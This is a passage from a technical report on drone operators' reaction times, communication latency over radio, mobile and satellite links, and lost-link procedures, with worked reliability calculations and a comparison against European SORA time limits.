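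Radio call times match even more closely. In the air-taxi study, pilots had to report when they left a block of airspace, and the controller acknowledged the report. These exchanges averaged 9.6 seconds with four aircraft and 9.4 with twelve, compared with 10.9 seconds for an instruction and readback with crewed aircraft. Saephan and Sadler left out 42 irregular exchanges, including 26 in which the pilot forgot the readback, so real calls would sometimes take longer.

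People in both jobs can also perform worse when they have too little work or too much. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, a 1997 study by the US National Academies found that controllers made errors under both high and low workload.

But controllers are normally busy, and they often act on a conflict before the alert appears. A drone supervisor's attention may have wandered after half an hour with nothing to do. The reaction time of a controller who has been following two aircraft for several minutes will underestimate that of an operator who has just looked up from a phone.

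Training widens the difference between controllers and drone operators. Controllers go through selection, earn a licence and learn the traffic patterns of their own sectors. Even so, the professional controllers tested by Brookings and colleagues needed about six hours of practice before they could get through the researchers' scenarios without a crash. Drone operators range from military pilots with more than a thousand hours to people with a certificate for small drones. An experienced military pilot might respond to a traffic alert as fast as a controller, but we can't assume that a newcomer would.

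Controllers and drone operators also have to detect different problems. A controller looks for aircraft on converging paths, on a display designed to show them. A drone operator must also notice failing batteries, drifting sensors and navigation errors, and then work out what caused them. On a crewed aircraft the pilots do this, so research on controllers doesn't measure how long it takes.

A controller has to instruct a pilot, who spends seconds repeating the instruction and setting the controls. A drone operator can save that time by commanding the aircraft directly. But if a controller overlooks a conflict, the pilots may still see the other aircraft or get a collision warning, so a missed alert could be far more dangerous with a drone that cannot avoid a collision itself.

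Unlike an astronaut, a drone operator can have a room full of colleagues to help. In plans for flights at NASA's Langley Research Center, an operator can hand an aircraft in trouble to someone else, who then concentrates on it. Aptima notes that this assumes the handover can happen quickly. The receiving operator still has to understand the problem, so the handover adds to the response time.

### Which controllers' times a designer can use

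A controller's time can represent some parts of a drone operator's response better than others. The table leaves out signal travel time.

| Part of the response | Figure from air traffic control | Value for drone operators | What would replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a traffic alert, up to a decision | Mean 17.7 s, 95th percentile 30 s | Usable for an attentive operator with one aircraft, but too low after a long quiet period or with several aircraft | Times of the alert, the first look at it and the first command |
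| Noticing a problem without an alarm | None | No usable figure, and a controller's alert time would be far too low | Hidden faults at random moments in long shifts |
| Diagnosing a machine fault | None | No usable figure | Simulated faults, timed until the operator chooses the right remedy |
| Speaking with a controller or pilot | Mean 10.9 s, 95th percentile 22.5 s | Usable | Recordings from both ends of the radio link |
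| Entering a command | 43 to 105 s on average for a first route entry | Too high for a simple turn, while a controller's spoken order leaves this step out | The control station's log of first and final commands |
| Changing the flight path | Mean 16.7 s from the end of an instruction to a visible turn | Probably too high, because it includes a pilot's readback and actions | The drone's own flight log |
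| Not responding at all | 26% of alerts never mentioned in a busy simulation | Not transferable, because it depends on the workload, the alarms and who else can act | Every alert and fault counted, including those without a response |

For traffic alerts, the borrowed figures can be checked against drone pilots' measured times. In 1992, the estimated mean time from a computer's proposal to the end of a pilot's readback was 28.6 seconds. The drone pilots tested by Fern and colleagues took 34 seconds from the alert to their final command with the advanced displays and 42 seconds with the basic one. A designer using the 1992 figure would have allowed about 5 to 13 seconds too little.

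The two figures are this close partly by luck, because two errors in the borrowed figure cancel to some extent. It includes a radio exchange that a drone pilot can skip in an emergency, but omits the time needed to work out a manoeuvre and enter it. The errors might not cancel with a slower control panel or a harder decision, so a designer should estimate each step separately and use drone pilots' own times where they exist.

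No such correction is possible for faults without an alarm, so those faults need new measurements. An experiment can time the response from the start of the fault, which avoids having to know when the person noticed it. The industrial control-room study *Managing the unexpected* (2025) did this with a fault triggered 60 seconds into the experiment. In some scenarios, the study recorded when the operator switched a nitrogen valve from automatic to manual control, when the operator set it correctly and when the pressure alarm stopped. It called the first of these "reaction time", although that time includes noticing the fault and deciding what to do.

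A version for drone operators would need longer sessions and unpredictable faults, because operators who expect a fault after a minute will be waiting for it. If operators worked normal shifts in a realistic simulator, with two hidden faults at random times in each shift, researchers could collect 59 cases in 30 shifts. Preferably, the cases would come from many operators, since one person's responses are not independent. Researchers would also have to report the share of faults that got no response.

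Companies could collect similar evidence from real flights. Engineers can often work out from sensor records when a fault began. The control station could record when the alarm appeared, when the operator opened that drone's display and when the operator sent each command. An eye tracker could show when the operator first looked at the warning, but not whether they understood it. Companies would also need to check flights without an alarm, because a log that starts with the alarm leaves out every fault the software failed to detect.

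## Communication delay and loss of the link

A drone operator sees another aircraft later than a pilot in a cockpit would, because the camera, radio link and computer each take some time. The operator's command then takes time to travel back to the drone. Response times borrowed from air traffic control do not include these delays.

Communication latency is the time data or voice takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Some sources report the one-way time and others the round-trip time, so figures for the same link can differ by a factor of two.

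### What the delay consists of

If a drone's camera takes 30 pictures a second, it doesn't capture an event that happens just after one picture until the next, about 33 milliseconds later. The drone then compresses the video and transmits it by radio, and the data may pass through base stations, satellites and ground networks. Each relay can add a delay if other traffic is waiting. At the control station, a computer decodes the video and often holds it briefly before displaying it, so that the picture doesn't stutter when some data arrives late.

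The command sent back is much smaller than the video, but the autopilot still has to process it, and the motors or control surfaces have to respond. In a study of remote driving, Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) distinguish network, processing and actuation delays, and note that network delay can vary with location, congestion and weather.

The delay can differ considerably between the two directions of the link. At the robotaxi company Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to get from the vehicle to the remote worker but only 80 milliseconds to get back, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Video probably accounts for much of the difference.

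### Radio, mobile networks and satellites

Direct radio is the fastest link. Baltaci, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs*, equipped a drone with three links at an Airbus test site near Munich. In measurements on the ground, a round trip took about 5 milliseconds by direct radio, 30 over a private 5G network and 150 to 200 through low-orbit satellites.

A satellite link can be faster than a mobile network. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports flights over the US countryside by a drone carrying a Starlink terminal and a modem for Verizon's 4G network. Through Starlink, 95 per cent of round trips took less than 50 milliseconds, while over the mobile network only about 80 per cent took less than 150 milliseconds.

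Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 kilometres, so a signal sent straight up and down and its reply travel a total of about 2,200 kilometres, which takes 7 milliseconds at the speed of light. The rest of the delay comes from slanting paths, equipment and the network on the ground. These may explain why the two teams got such different results from low-orbit satellites.

With a geostationary satellite, distance matters much more. The satellite stays above one point on the equator because it takes exactly a day to circle the Earth, and it can do this only at a height of 35,786 kilometres. The shortest possible one-way delay, up to the satellite and down again, is

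2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km/s = 0.239 s

A round trip therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds, however good the equipment is. This minimum assumes the drone and the control station are both directly below the satellite. If both are at the edge of its view, each leg is about 41,700 kilometres long and the minimum rises to 0.56 seconds.

*Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022) reports RTCA's estimate that a complete command link could achieve a one-way latency of 720 milliseconds through a geostationary satellite and 226 milliseconds through ground stations. The signal's journey through space accounts for only about a third of the satellite delay, and the remainder can be reduced.

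| Link | Round trip | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | about 5 ms | Baltaci and colleagues, on the ground |
| Private 5G network | about 30 ms | Baltaci and colleagues, on the ground |
| Public 4G network, rural | 80% under 150 ms | Chintareddy and colleagues, in flight |
| Low-orbit satellites | 95% under 50 ms | Chintareddy and colleagues, in flight |
| Low-orbit satellites | 150 to 200 ms | Baltaci and colleagues, on the ground |
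| Complete command link, ground stations | about 450 ms | RTCA's one-way estimate, doubled |
| Complete command link, geostationary satellite | about 1,440 ms | RTCA's one-way estimate, doubled |

The first five rows give network times for data and exclude the delays added by the camera, video compression and display, so an operator's picture will be older than these figures indicate.

The delay also changes during a flight. A drone high up is in view of many base stations, and its modem often switches between them. In one flight by Chintareddy and colleagues, the modem switched about once every 8.5 seconds at heights of roughly 80 to 130 metres, three times as often as on the ground before take-off. Slightly more than half of the switches shortened the round trip, but the worst lengthened it by 275 milliseconds. A satellite terminal has to face the sky, and when the researchers tilted theirs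 60 degrees to the south on the ground, the round trip rose above 800 milliseconds. Ordinary banking in flight had little effect.

### The operator sees the past

A drone flying at 20 metres per second with a one-second video delay is 20 metres beyond the place where the operator sees it. If the command takes another second to arrive, the drone will have flown 40 metres from that place, even if the operator reacts instantly. With a total delay of 50 milliseconds for video and command, it will have flown one metre.

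Whether the delay matters depends on the task. An operator keeping a drone 4,000 feet away from other aircraft can tolerate a position error of 20 metres, but one steering it under a bridge cannot. Software can estimate a steadily flying drone's current position from its last known position and speed, and show it on screen. It cannot do the same for an event that nobody has seen yet, such as another aircraft's sudden turn.

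Waymo, whose robotaxis can ask remote workers for advice, had this kind of problem at a traffic light. In March 2026, Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* described an incident in which a remote worker told a Waymo car to turn left because the light looked yellow in the video, although it had already turned red on the street. Axios took the case from an article by Missy Cummings, the former Navy pilot whose research on operators' wait times led to the revised capacity formula.

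The account does not give the length of the delay or describe what the car did next. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. If a yellow light lasts four seconds and the video is 250 milliseconds late, the real light is already red for the last sixteenth of the time it looks yellow on screen. The worker was therefore either unlucky or watching video with a longer delay than usual.

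Waymo has some of its remote workers in the Philippines. Cummings argues that remote workers should be closer to the cars, while Waymo told Markey's office that network infrastructure matters more than distance. Distance and infrastructure probably both contribute to the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so crossing the roughly 11,000 kilometres between San Francisco and Manila takes at least 55 milliseconds, about half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

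Other robotaxi companies reported average one-way latencies of 100 to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333. Tesla and Aurora provided no figures, although Tesla allows its remote workers to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. There is no federal limit on latency. The office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but most of the companies' remote workers advise the car rather than steer it.

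A car can guard against outdated advice because its own cameras detect the traffic light almost immediately. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. But investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker instead of rejecting it, and had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Markey's office asks whether late video contributed, but has no evidence that it did.

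### Overcorrecting, or moving and waiting

Delay causes a different problem when the operator steers continuously. The operator makes a correction based on an old picture and overshoots, and the next correction, in the other direction, is also late.

A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Let x be the drone's distance from its intended path, and suppose that the operator steers back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen, which is τ seconds old:

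dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

The number k describes how strongly the operator corrects, and τ is the delay, which has to include the command's travel time and the operator's own reaction time. Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. If kτ is above 1/e, or about 0.37, the drone swings past the path before settling. If kτ is above π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. With k = 2 per second, which would halve an error in about a third of a second without delay, the drone begins to overshoot at a delay of 0.18 seconds, and the swings start to grow at 0.79 seconds. An operator who corrects half as strongly can tolerate twice the delay but takes longer to get back on course. A real drone is more complicated than this model.

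Operators can avoid overshooting by moving a little and then waiting, but this takes time. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), William Ferrell found that the time needed to complete a task with a remote arm rose in proportion to the number of waits. Later experiments confirmed this for a more versatile arm and showed that delay most affected the parts of a task that needed the greatest precision. A job with ten waits would take at least 5 seconds longer over a link with a half-second round trip, and at least 14 seconds longer over RTCA's geostationary link.

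Moving and waiting works for an arm that stays where it is. An aeroplane keeps flying while its pilot waits.

*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people drove a mobile robot remotely with several different delays. The first significant loss of speed and accuracy appeared between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Shorter delays may also impair performance, because the study was small (its statistics imply ten participants) and could easily have missed a slight effect.

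Delay also impairs software that steers by video. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 simulated drives by an automatic lane-keeping system. The system stayed in its lane reliably when the one-way video delay was below 150 milliseconds, but the share of completed drives fell sharply between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Delaying the commands as well made the system unstable sooner. A person might slow down or steer more gently, so the exact limits may not apply to human drivers.

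Small racing drones need much faster corrections. In *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control* (Singh, 2025), nine pilots flew a simulated race course with delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds while a headset recorded their brain activity. At 100 milliseconds and medium joystick sensitivity, the headset's stress score was 13 per cent above the baseline for novices, 8 per cent for intermediate pilots and 6 per cent for advanced ones. At high sensitivity, the increases were 18, 13 and 10 per cent, and novices and intermediate pilots overcorrected repeatedly.

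In the model, a sensitive joystick raises k, so a shorter delay is enough to cause overshooting. But nine people across three skill levels are too few for precise comparisons. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the highest stress increase for novices, with 20 to 25 per cent in the text and 18 per cent in the table.

Singh and Geary (2026), in *Latency, Sensitivity & Optimizing Workload in Drone Control*, repeated the experiment with three people with ADHD, three with autism and three with dyslexia. With the longest delay and the most sensitive joystick, stress rose by 15 per cent in those with ADHD, 12 per cent in those with autism and 9 per cent in those with dyslexia. Singh and Geary conclude that neurodivergent people have their own workload thresholds, but the experiment had no comparison group, and these increases are close to the 10 to 18 per cent in the earlier study.

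### Air combat with delayed controls

Dogfights are a severe test of delayed steering because both aircraft keep changing direction. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (2022), Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fight a computer-controlled opponent in a virtual-reality simulator. Each pilot flew 12 fights, half starting at high speed and half at low speed, with round-trip delays of 0 to 1.25 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds. The score for a fight ranged from 1, for a pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, to −1 for the reverse.

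A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was 0.41 lower in the high-speed fights and 0.47 lower in the low-speed ones. In earlier trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

At shorter delays, the pilots mainly had trouble with rolling too far or not far enough. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also lost control of their speed, because the throttle responded late too. They tended to repeat an action until it worked, and only then looked at the wider situation again. Thirtyacre compares this to moving and waiting. In the high-speed fights, scores hardly changed between delays of 0.5 and 1 second, probably because pilots could hold a steady turn and needed fewer corrections.

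On average, the pilots kept an advantage even with the longest delay, but their simulated aircraft could turn much harder than the opponent's. If the aircraft were equal, Thirtyacre expects that the same loss of performance would probably lead to the delayed pilot's defeat.

Thirtyacre gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1 second for military drones flown beyond the horizon, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for a round trip. RTCA's estimate for a geostationary link is 1.44 seconds, longer than any delay in the main experiment and slightly below the delay at which pilots began to crash. Such a link is unsuitable for steering a fighter by hand but could still carry a new heading to an autopilot. Thirtyacre recommends automating speed control and showing pilots a predicted position to help them aim their turns.

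### Delayed voices on a shared frequency

An operator who talks to air traffic control by radio faces another delay. The operator's voice travels over the command link to the drone, whose radio then transmits it to the controller and nearby pilots. Their replies come back the same way. The FAA allows a one-way voice delay of up to 390 milliseconds, with 350 for its communication equipment and 40 for the aircraft's equipment and the radio signal's journey. Hayashi and colleagues expected a delay, including the voice equipment, of about 400 milliseconds for a drone with a ground-based link and 900 for one with a satellite link, both above the limit.

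When a pilot thinks for two seconds before answering, everyone on the frequency hears the same silence. With a delayed link, the operator hears the frequency late, so it may still sound clear after someone else has started speaking. If the operator then transmits, the two messages overlap, which controllers call a step-on. This can make one or both messages unintelligible, so people have to repeat them.

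With a one-way delay of two seconds, an operator who starts speaking cannot yet hear any call that began in the previous two seconds, and nobody else can hear the operator for the next two. Calls can therefore collide within a four-second window, compared with 0.8 seconds for a delay of 400 milliseconds. If other calls began at random every 15 seconds on average, the chance of one beginning in that window would be 23 per cent with the two-second delay and 5 per cent with the 400-millisecond delay.

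Hayashi and colleagues simulated a busy sector north of San Francisco to see how voice delay affects traffic, using eight retired controllers and eight remote pilots. Each pair worked six runs of about 45 minutes, with one-way delays of 400, 900 and 2,000 milliseconds in light and heavy traffic. Only one aircraft, an unmanned cargo plane, had delayed voice communication.

The 2,000-millisecond delay added an average of 1.75 step-ons per run involving the remote pilot, compared with the 400-millisecond delay. In heavy traffic, it also increased the controllers' workload, and six of the eight said they had changed how they communicated with other aircraft. Some ignored the drone when they were busy, while others gave it priority and made crewed aircraft wait.

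Each run included one aircraft that the drone had to avoid and the controller could not see. The pilot was supposed to get the controller's approval before turning. The alert rose to its urgent level in 5 of 16 runs with the longest delay, 2 of 16 with the shortest (400 milliseconds), and none at 900 milliseconds. The difference between the longest and shortest delays was statistically significant in the researchers' analysis, but it would not be in a simple comparison of 5 runs with 2. In one run, overlapping radio transmissions blocked the pilot's call twice, and the pilot turned without approval. The pilot saw no problem with this, but a controller from another session warned that an unannounced turn into busy traffic could be serious.

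Hayashi and colleagues found no major harm from delays of 400 or 900 milliseconds, both above the FAA limit. They warn that this does not prove such delays are safe, because the people playing the other pilots waited more patiently than real pilots would, and commands to the drone were not delayed.

Earlier studies also found that the effect depends on how busy the frequency is. Nadler and colleagues delayed every aircraft's voice by up to about half a second and found more step-ons only when controllers had very many calls to handle. Comstock and colleagues delayed only a drone's voice, by up to 1.8 seconds, and found no increase in controllers' workload in moderate traffic. People may also fail to recognise delay as the cause of a problem. In the 1960s, Riesz and Klemmer at Bell Telephone Laboratories secretly added delays to colleagues' phone lines. Most callers didn't notice, and those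 who felt something was wrong tended to blame the other person for being inattentive or interrupting.

### When the link is lost

A connection can stay open and still deliver information too late. Suppose a camera produces 10 megabits of video a second and the link can carry only 5. If the software delivers every picture in order, the operator's view falls another half second behind every second, so after ten seconds it is five seconds old.

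Baltaci and colleagues saw this kind of failure in flight. Their drone sent video-like data at 10 megabits a second over all three links at once, but the satellite and 5G links could each carry only about 5. When the direct radio dropped out, the connection survived, but data piled up and then arrived in bursts. The researchers therefore distinguish between keeping at least one link open and keeping the age of the data below a fixed limit. Only the second is enough for an operator who has to act on the picture.

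When a link is lost, the delay has no upper limit. Software cannot distinguish a late message from one that will never arrive, so it has to wait for a set time before treating the link as lost. A brief interruption can send the drone off its route if that time is short, but if it is long, the drone flies on without supervision. Baltaci and colleagues found that the direct radio and 5G links reconnected within a few seconds, whereas the satellite link took a few minutes.

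A robotaxi that loses contact can usually pull over and stop, but a large drone has to keep flying, and the air traffic controller needs to know where it will go. In the FAA simulation of lost links at high altitude, the drone transmitted transponder code 7400 to signal the failure. Thompson and colleagues varied how long the controller waited to receive the new route (one or four minutes) and how long after that the drone turned onto it (two or four minutes).

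The researchers concluded that controllers could wait up to four minutes for the drone's route, although they preferred to have it sooner. Controllers then needed at least four more minutes to move other traffic and warn neighbouring sectors before the drone turned. If both waits last four minutes, the faster of the two simulated drones, flying at 330 knots, covers 44 nautical miles between the signal and the turn.

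Neither figure is an exact limit. The experiment tested no wait longer than four minutes, so controllers might have managed with a longer wait for the route. The evidence about the turn is mixed. Controllers said they wanted more time and rated their workload lower with four minutes than with two, but they also rated overall safety slightly lower.

The times when controllers entered the route in their computers are clearer evidence for a longer wait. With only two minutes' notice, many had not finished entering it when the drone turned. When the drone's pilot reads the route over the radio, even a four-minute wait ends only 12 seconds after the average last correction. Nearly all controllers had finished within seven minutes, but the slowest took more than ten. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a wait of around seven minutes may give controllers the best chance to prepare.

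Getting the route sooner did not always help controllers, who rated overall safety at 6.9 out of 10 when the pilot read it out one minute after the signal and 8.5 when the pilot waited four minutes. Some said they had not had time to prepare for the long, seven-part message. Automatic delivery avoided this problem, but one controller did not notice the small marker indicating the new message and never entered the route.

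The simulation never had more than one drone with a lost link at a time, and some controllers said the traffic put less pressure on them than real traffic would. If a satellite failure cut off several drones at once, controllers would probably take longer to respond.

Controllers would not have to wait for the route if they knew it in advance. In a companion simulation near airports, Thompson and colleagues gave drones standard lost-link routes, similar to the published arrival and departure routes that crewed aircraft follow. Ten controllers, working in pairs, rated these procedures effective, though they could still talk to the drone's pilot throughout. Some airports may need the drone to circle before it returns, but the researchers recommend that each airport keep its own procedures consistent so that controllers know which way a drone will turn.

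## Adding reaction time and delay to see whether a human can intervene

A drone that has lost its link may fly on for minutes before it endangers other traffic, while two drones flying towards each other may have less than half a minute before they collide. Adding up the delays and comparing the total with the time available shows whether a person can intervene in time.

### The sum and the test

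The total response time T has six parts:

T = detection + downlink + wait + human response + uplink + manoeuvre

The wait lasts until the operator turns to the vehicle, and the human response lasts from then until the operator enters the command. The manoeuvre lasts until the vehicle is out of danger. Many experiments start timing at an alert, so their response times already include some of the wait, and a designer who adds the full wait to them counts that part twice.

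If A is the available time, the intervention works when T ≤ A. Both times vary from case to case, so the reliability of human intervention is the probability P(T ≤ A).

Risk analysts use the same test for crews in nuclear power plants. They have usually worked with a single figure for the time a task requires, such as the mean or the 95th percentile. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that this can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. They instead estimate the whole distribution of required times, starting with the times that control-room crews needed in simulated accidents. The available time also has a distribution, since one accident may develop faster than another.

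In *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (2022), Franklin, Grasso and Levine of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the test to a worker who has to leave a small room within 60 seconds of a leak of uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive and radioactive gas. They had no measurements, so each guessed the shortest and longest escape times. Their guesses ranged from 10 to 52 seconds. They took the midpoint, 31 seconds, as the mean and a quarter of the range, 10.5 seconds, as the standard deviation. If escape times are normally distributed, the chance of needing more than 60 seconds is about 0.3 per cent.

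This small probability depends heavily on the assumed spread. Franklin and colleagues treated 10 and 52 seconds as roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles, and divided the range by four to estimate the standard deviation. But those percentiles are only 3.3 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, which gives a standard deviation of 12.8 seconds and a failure probability of 1.2 per cent, four times the original estimate.

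Running out of time was also the smaller danger. Franklin and colleagues separately estimated a 19.7 per cent chance that the worker would make a mistake even with enough time, mainly by staying to finish a job that would be unsafe to leave undone. They combined the two probabilities as follows:

1 − (1 − 0.197) × (1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.20

A drone operator can likewise fail with plenty of time left, by choosing the wrong manoeuvre or never responding. P(T ≤ A) is therefore the chance of success for an operator who responds correctly.

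### Two drones head on

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 20 metres per second each. They approach at 40 metres per second, so an alert at a distance of 1,000 metres comes 25 seconds before they meet. If the avoiding manoeuvre takes 5 seconds and the link adds 1 second in total, the operator has

25 − 5 − 1 = 19 seconds

to notice the alert, decide and send a command.

The controllers who judged a computer's proposals in 1992 had a median response time of 16 seconds and a 90th percentile of 27 seconds. If the operator's times were the same, more than half but fewer than nine in ten responses would come soon enough. Linear interpolation between the two percentiles gives about 61 per cent. The true share is probably a little higher, because responses usually become rarer as times get longer.

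Cutting the link delay from 1 second to 0.1 would barely help, since it leaves 19.9 seconds and raises the estimate only from 61 to 64 per cent. An alert at 2,000 metres leaves 44 seconds, which is longer than the controllers' 95th percentile response time of 30 seconds. Even that would not leave enough time for every response, since the slowest controller took 71 seconds.

The odds are much worse if the operator has to pass the instruction to someone else by radio and hear it read back. Combining the 1992 controller times with recorded radio exchanges gives a 10th percentile of 18 seconds for the two steps together, so only slightly more than one attempt in ten would finish within 19 seconds.

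| Distance at alert | Link delay | Time left for people | Operator acts alone | Operator uses the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 s | 19 s | about 61% in time | just over 10% in time |
| 1,000 m | 0.1 s | 19.9 s | about 64% in time | just over 10% in time |
| 2,000 m | 1 s | 44 s | over 95% in time | 90 to 95% in time |

A designer can also work backwards from the reaction time to find how early the alert must come. To cover 95 per cent of the controllers' times, it has to come 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 seconds before the drones meet, at a distance of 1,440 metres. Faster aircraft need a greater distance. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025) gives 50 to 140 knots as the expected cruising speed of aircraft for urban passenger flights. Two of them meeting head on at 140 knots each would together cover 2.8 nautical miles, or about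 5.2 kilometres, in the same 36 seconds.

The 5 seconds allowed for the manoeuvre matter more than the link delay. A drone flying at 20 metres per second and turning at 3 degrees per second moves only 13 metres sideways in 5 seconds. If it has to move 50 metres, it needs about 10 seconds. That leaves the operator 14 seconds, which is less than the controllers' median.

All these percentages rest on figures from other situations. The controllers checked a manoeuvre that a computer had already chosen, and nobody has timed drone operators in this exact situation. Simulations with military drone pilots gave mixed results. With one aircraft each, the pilots tested by Monk and colleagues would on average have met the 19-second limit with 7 seconds to spare, while those tested by Fern and colleagues would only just have begun to enter a command when the limit expired.

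The controllers' times also leave out the 26 per cent of alerts that they never mentioned. If an operator ignored the same share, the success rate would fall from 61 to 45 per cent, and no alert distance could raise it above 74 per cent.

### When only a few seconds are available

When the available time is much shorter, the link delay can determine whether the operator intervenes in time. Suppose an operator is steering a drone by video at 20 metres per second when an obstacle comes into view 70 metres ahead. If the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It covers the other 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the operator's reaction time and the link delay together can't exceed 1.5 seconds.

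An operator who is watching the picture and only has to brake can respond quickly. Assume response times are normally distributed with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds (invented figures).

| Delay of video and command together | Time left for the operator | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 s | under 1% |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 50% |
| 0.1 s | 1.4 s | 98% |

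Cutting the delay from 1 second to 0.1 turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, whereas in the head-on example it gained about 3 percentage points. For a small saving of Δ seconds, the gain in reliability is roughly

f(t) × Δ

where t is the time left for the person and f(t) is the density of response times at that point, meaning the share of responses per second. In the head-on example, about 3.6 per cent of the responses fall into each second around the limit, so saving a tenth of a second gains less than half a percentage point. In the braking example, the responses are packed so tightly around 1 second that the same saving can gain 20 points.

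A faster link therefore helps most when the operator is already paying attention and has little to decide. It cannot make up for the time an operator spends finding out which drone is in trouble.

### Heavy workload lengthens several parts at once

The head-on example assumed that the operator was free when the alert came. In the queueing example, where one operator handled several drones, a drone waited an average of 7 seconds for attention when there were three drones and 19 seconds when there were five. With three drones, an average wait would leave the operator 12 of the 19 seconds available in the head-on example, and with five it would leave none.

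Heavy workload can also slow the operator's decisions, so long waits and slow decisions tend to coincide. Suppose an operator is busy one time in ten. In quiet periods there is no wait and a decision takes 12 seconds. In busy periods the wait is 10 seconds and a decision takes 22, for a total of 32. If 30 seconds are available, the operator is late in every busy period, so the failure rate is 10 per cent. Treating the two delays as independent would underestimate it as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

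Assuming independence sometimes overstates the risk. With only 20 seconds available, the operator would still be late 10 per cent of the time, but the independent calculation would predict 19 per cent, because it spreads the long waits and slow decisions over more occasions. However, designers usually want a limit that covers nearly all responses, and at such a limit the assumption makes the system look safer than it is.

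The two controller simulations from 1992 are consistent with such a link. In the follow-up, alerts came about twice as often and controllers responded more slowly. Cardosi and colleagues also found that the share of unmentioned alerts rose from 13 to 26 per cent. Workload may explain only part of this, because the two studies differed in other ways.

Conflicts also overlapped in the follow-up. In 36 per cent of cases, the list on the controller's screen already showed a conflict when a new one appeared, which gave the controller more text to read and more aircraft to deal with.

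Choosing faster people would not solve this problem, because most of the variation in response time came from differences between alerts. The eight controllers' averages ranged only from 14.6 to 20.7 seconds, while single responses ranged from 3 to 71 seconds. A designer can reduce the variation between alerts by limiting how many problems reach an operator at once.

### Slow responses and lost messages near an airport

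Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues, in *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, tested how much delay a stream of arriving aircraft could absorb. They simulated 100 flights over about four hours, coming from three directions and merging on the way to a regional airport. Either 10, 30 or 50 of the flights were remotely piloted cargo aircraft, which were ATR 72s (twin-engined turboprops) or smaller, slower Cessna 208s. Software acted as the controller, predicting conflicts and choosing manoeuvres.

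The researchers set the response time of the remotely piloted aircraft to 0, 30, 60, 90 or 120 seconds. They also made the system lose up to half of the controller's messages. Without delays or lost messages, all aircraft kept the required distance, which near the airport was 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

No aircraft came too close to each other as long as the response time was at most 30 seconds and fewer than 20 per cent of messages were lost, but losses of separation appeared beyond those limits. With a response time of 120 seconds and half of the messages lost, 15 to 22 pairs of aircraft came too close, depending on the type and number of remotely piloted aircraft. The ATR 72s did worse than the Cessnas, perhaps because they fly faster and need more room to turn.

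The 30-second limit is not precise, because the next value tested was 60 seconds. Each combination of settings was simulated only once, and messages were lost at random. The scenarios had no wind, and the aircraft had no onboard equipment for avoiding other traffic, which might have prevented some of the losses.

Lost messages matter partly because they multiply the delay. If each attempt takes R seconds and fails with probability p, and the controller tries again after every failure, the average time until an instruction takes effect is

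R / (1 − p)

With 30 seconds per attempt and 20 per cent of messages lost, an instruction takes 37.5 seconds on average, but one in five takes at least 60 seconds and one in 25 at least 90. With half of the messages lost, one in eight takes two minutes or more. The aircraft get closer while this happens, so the conflict is harder to resolve with each new attempt.

The 30 seconds in this simulation started when the controller had chosen a manoeuvre and ended when the controller could see the aircraft begin it. They therefore exclude the time needed to notice the conflict and decide what to do.

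Crewed aircraft approaching Los Angeles began their turns well within 30 seconds on average, and even a satellite link would add little to that. But Bulusu and colleagues cite an experiment by Askelson and colleagues in which pilots flying a simulated Predator B drone by hand took up to a minute. So an average remote pilot may be fast enough for this traffic, but slower pilots may not be.

The danger did not show up in arrival times. With 50 ATR 72s and 20 per cent of messages lost, the average arrival delay fell from 96.5 to 48.5 seconds as the response time rose from 0 to 120 seconds. Aircraft that received their instructions late or not at all kept flying towards the airport, and the software sometimes sped up other aircraft to get them out of the way.

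### Time limits in European guidance

European guidance for drone operators sets an overall target for collision risk and suggests time limits for separate steps. *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), contains the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) method. For flights beyond the pilot's sight, SORA grades the airspace by the risk of meeting crewed aircraft.

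| | Low risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original collision risk that may remain | 66% | 33% |
| Share of other aircraft to detect | about 50% | about 90% |
| Time for the pilot to decide after the warning | no figure | 5 s |
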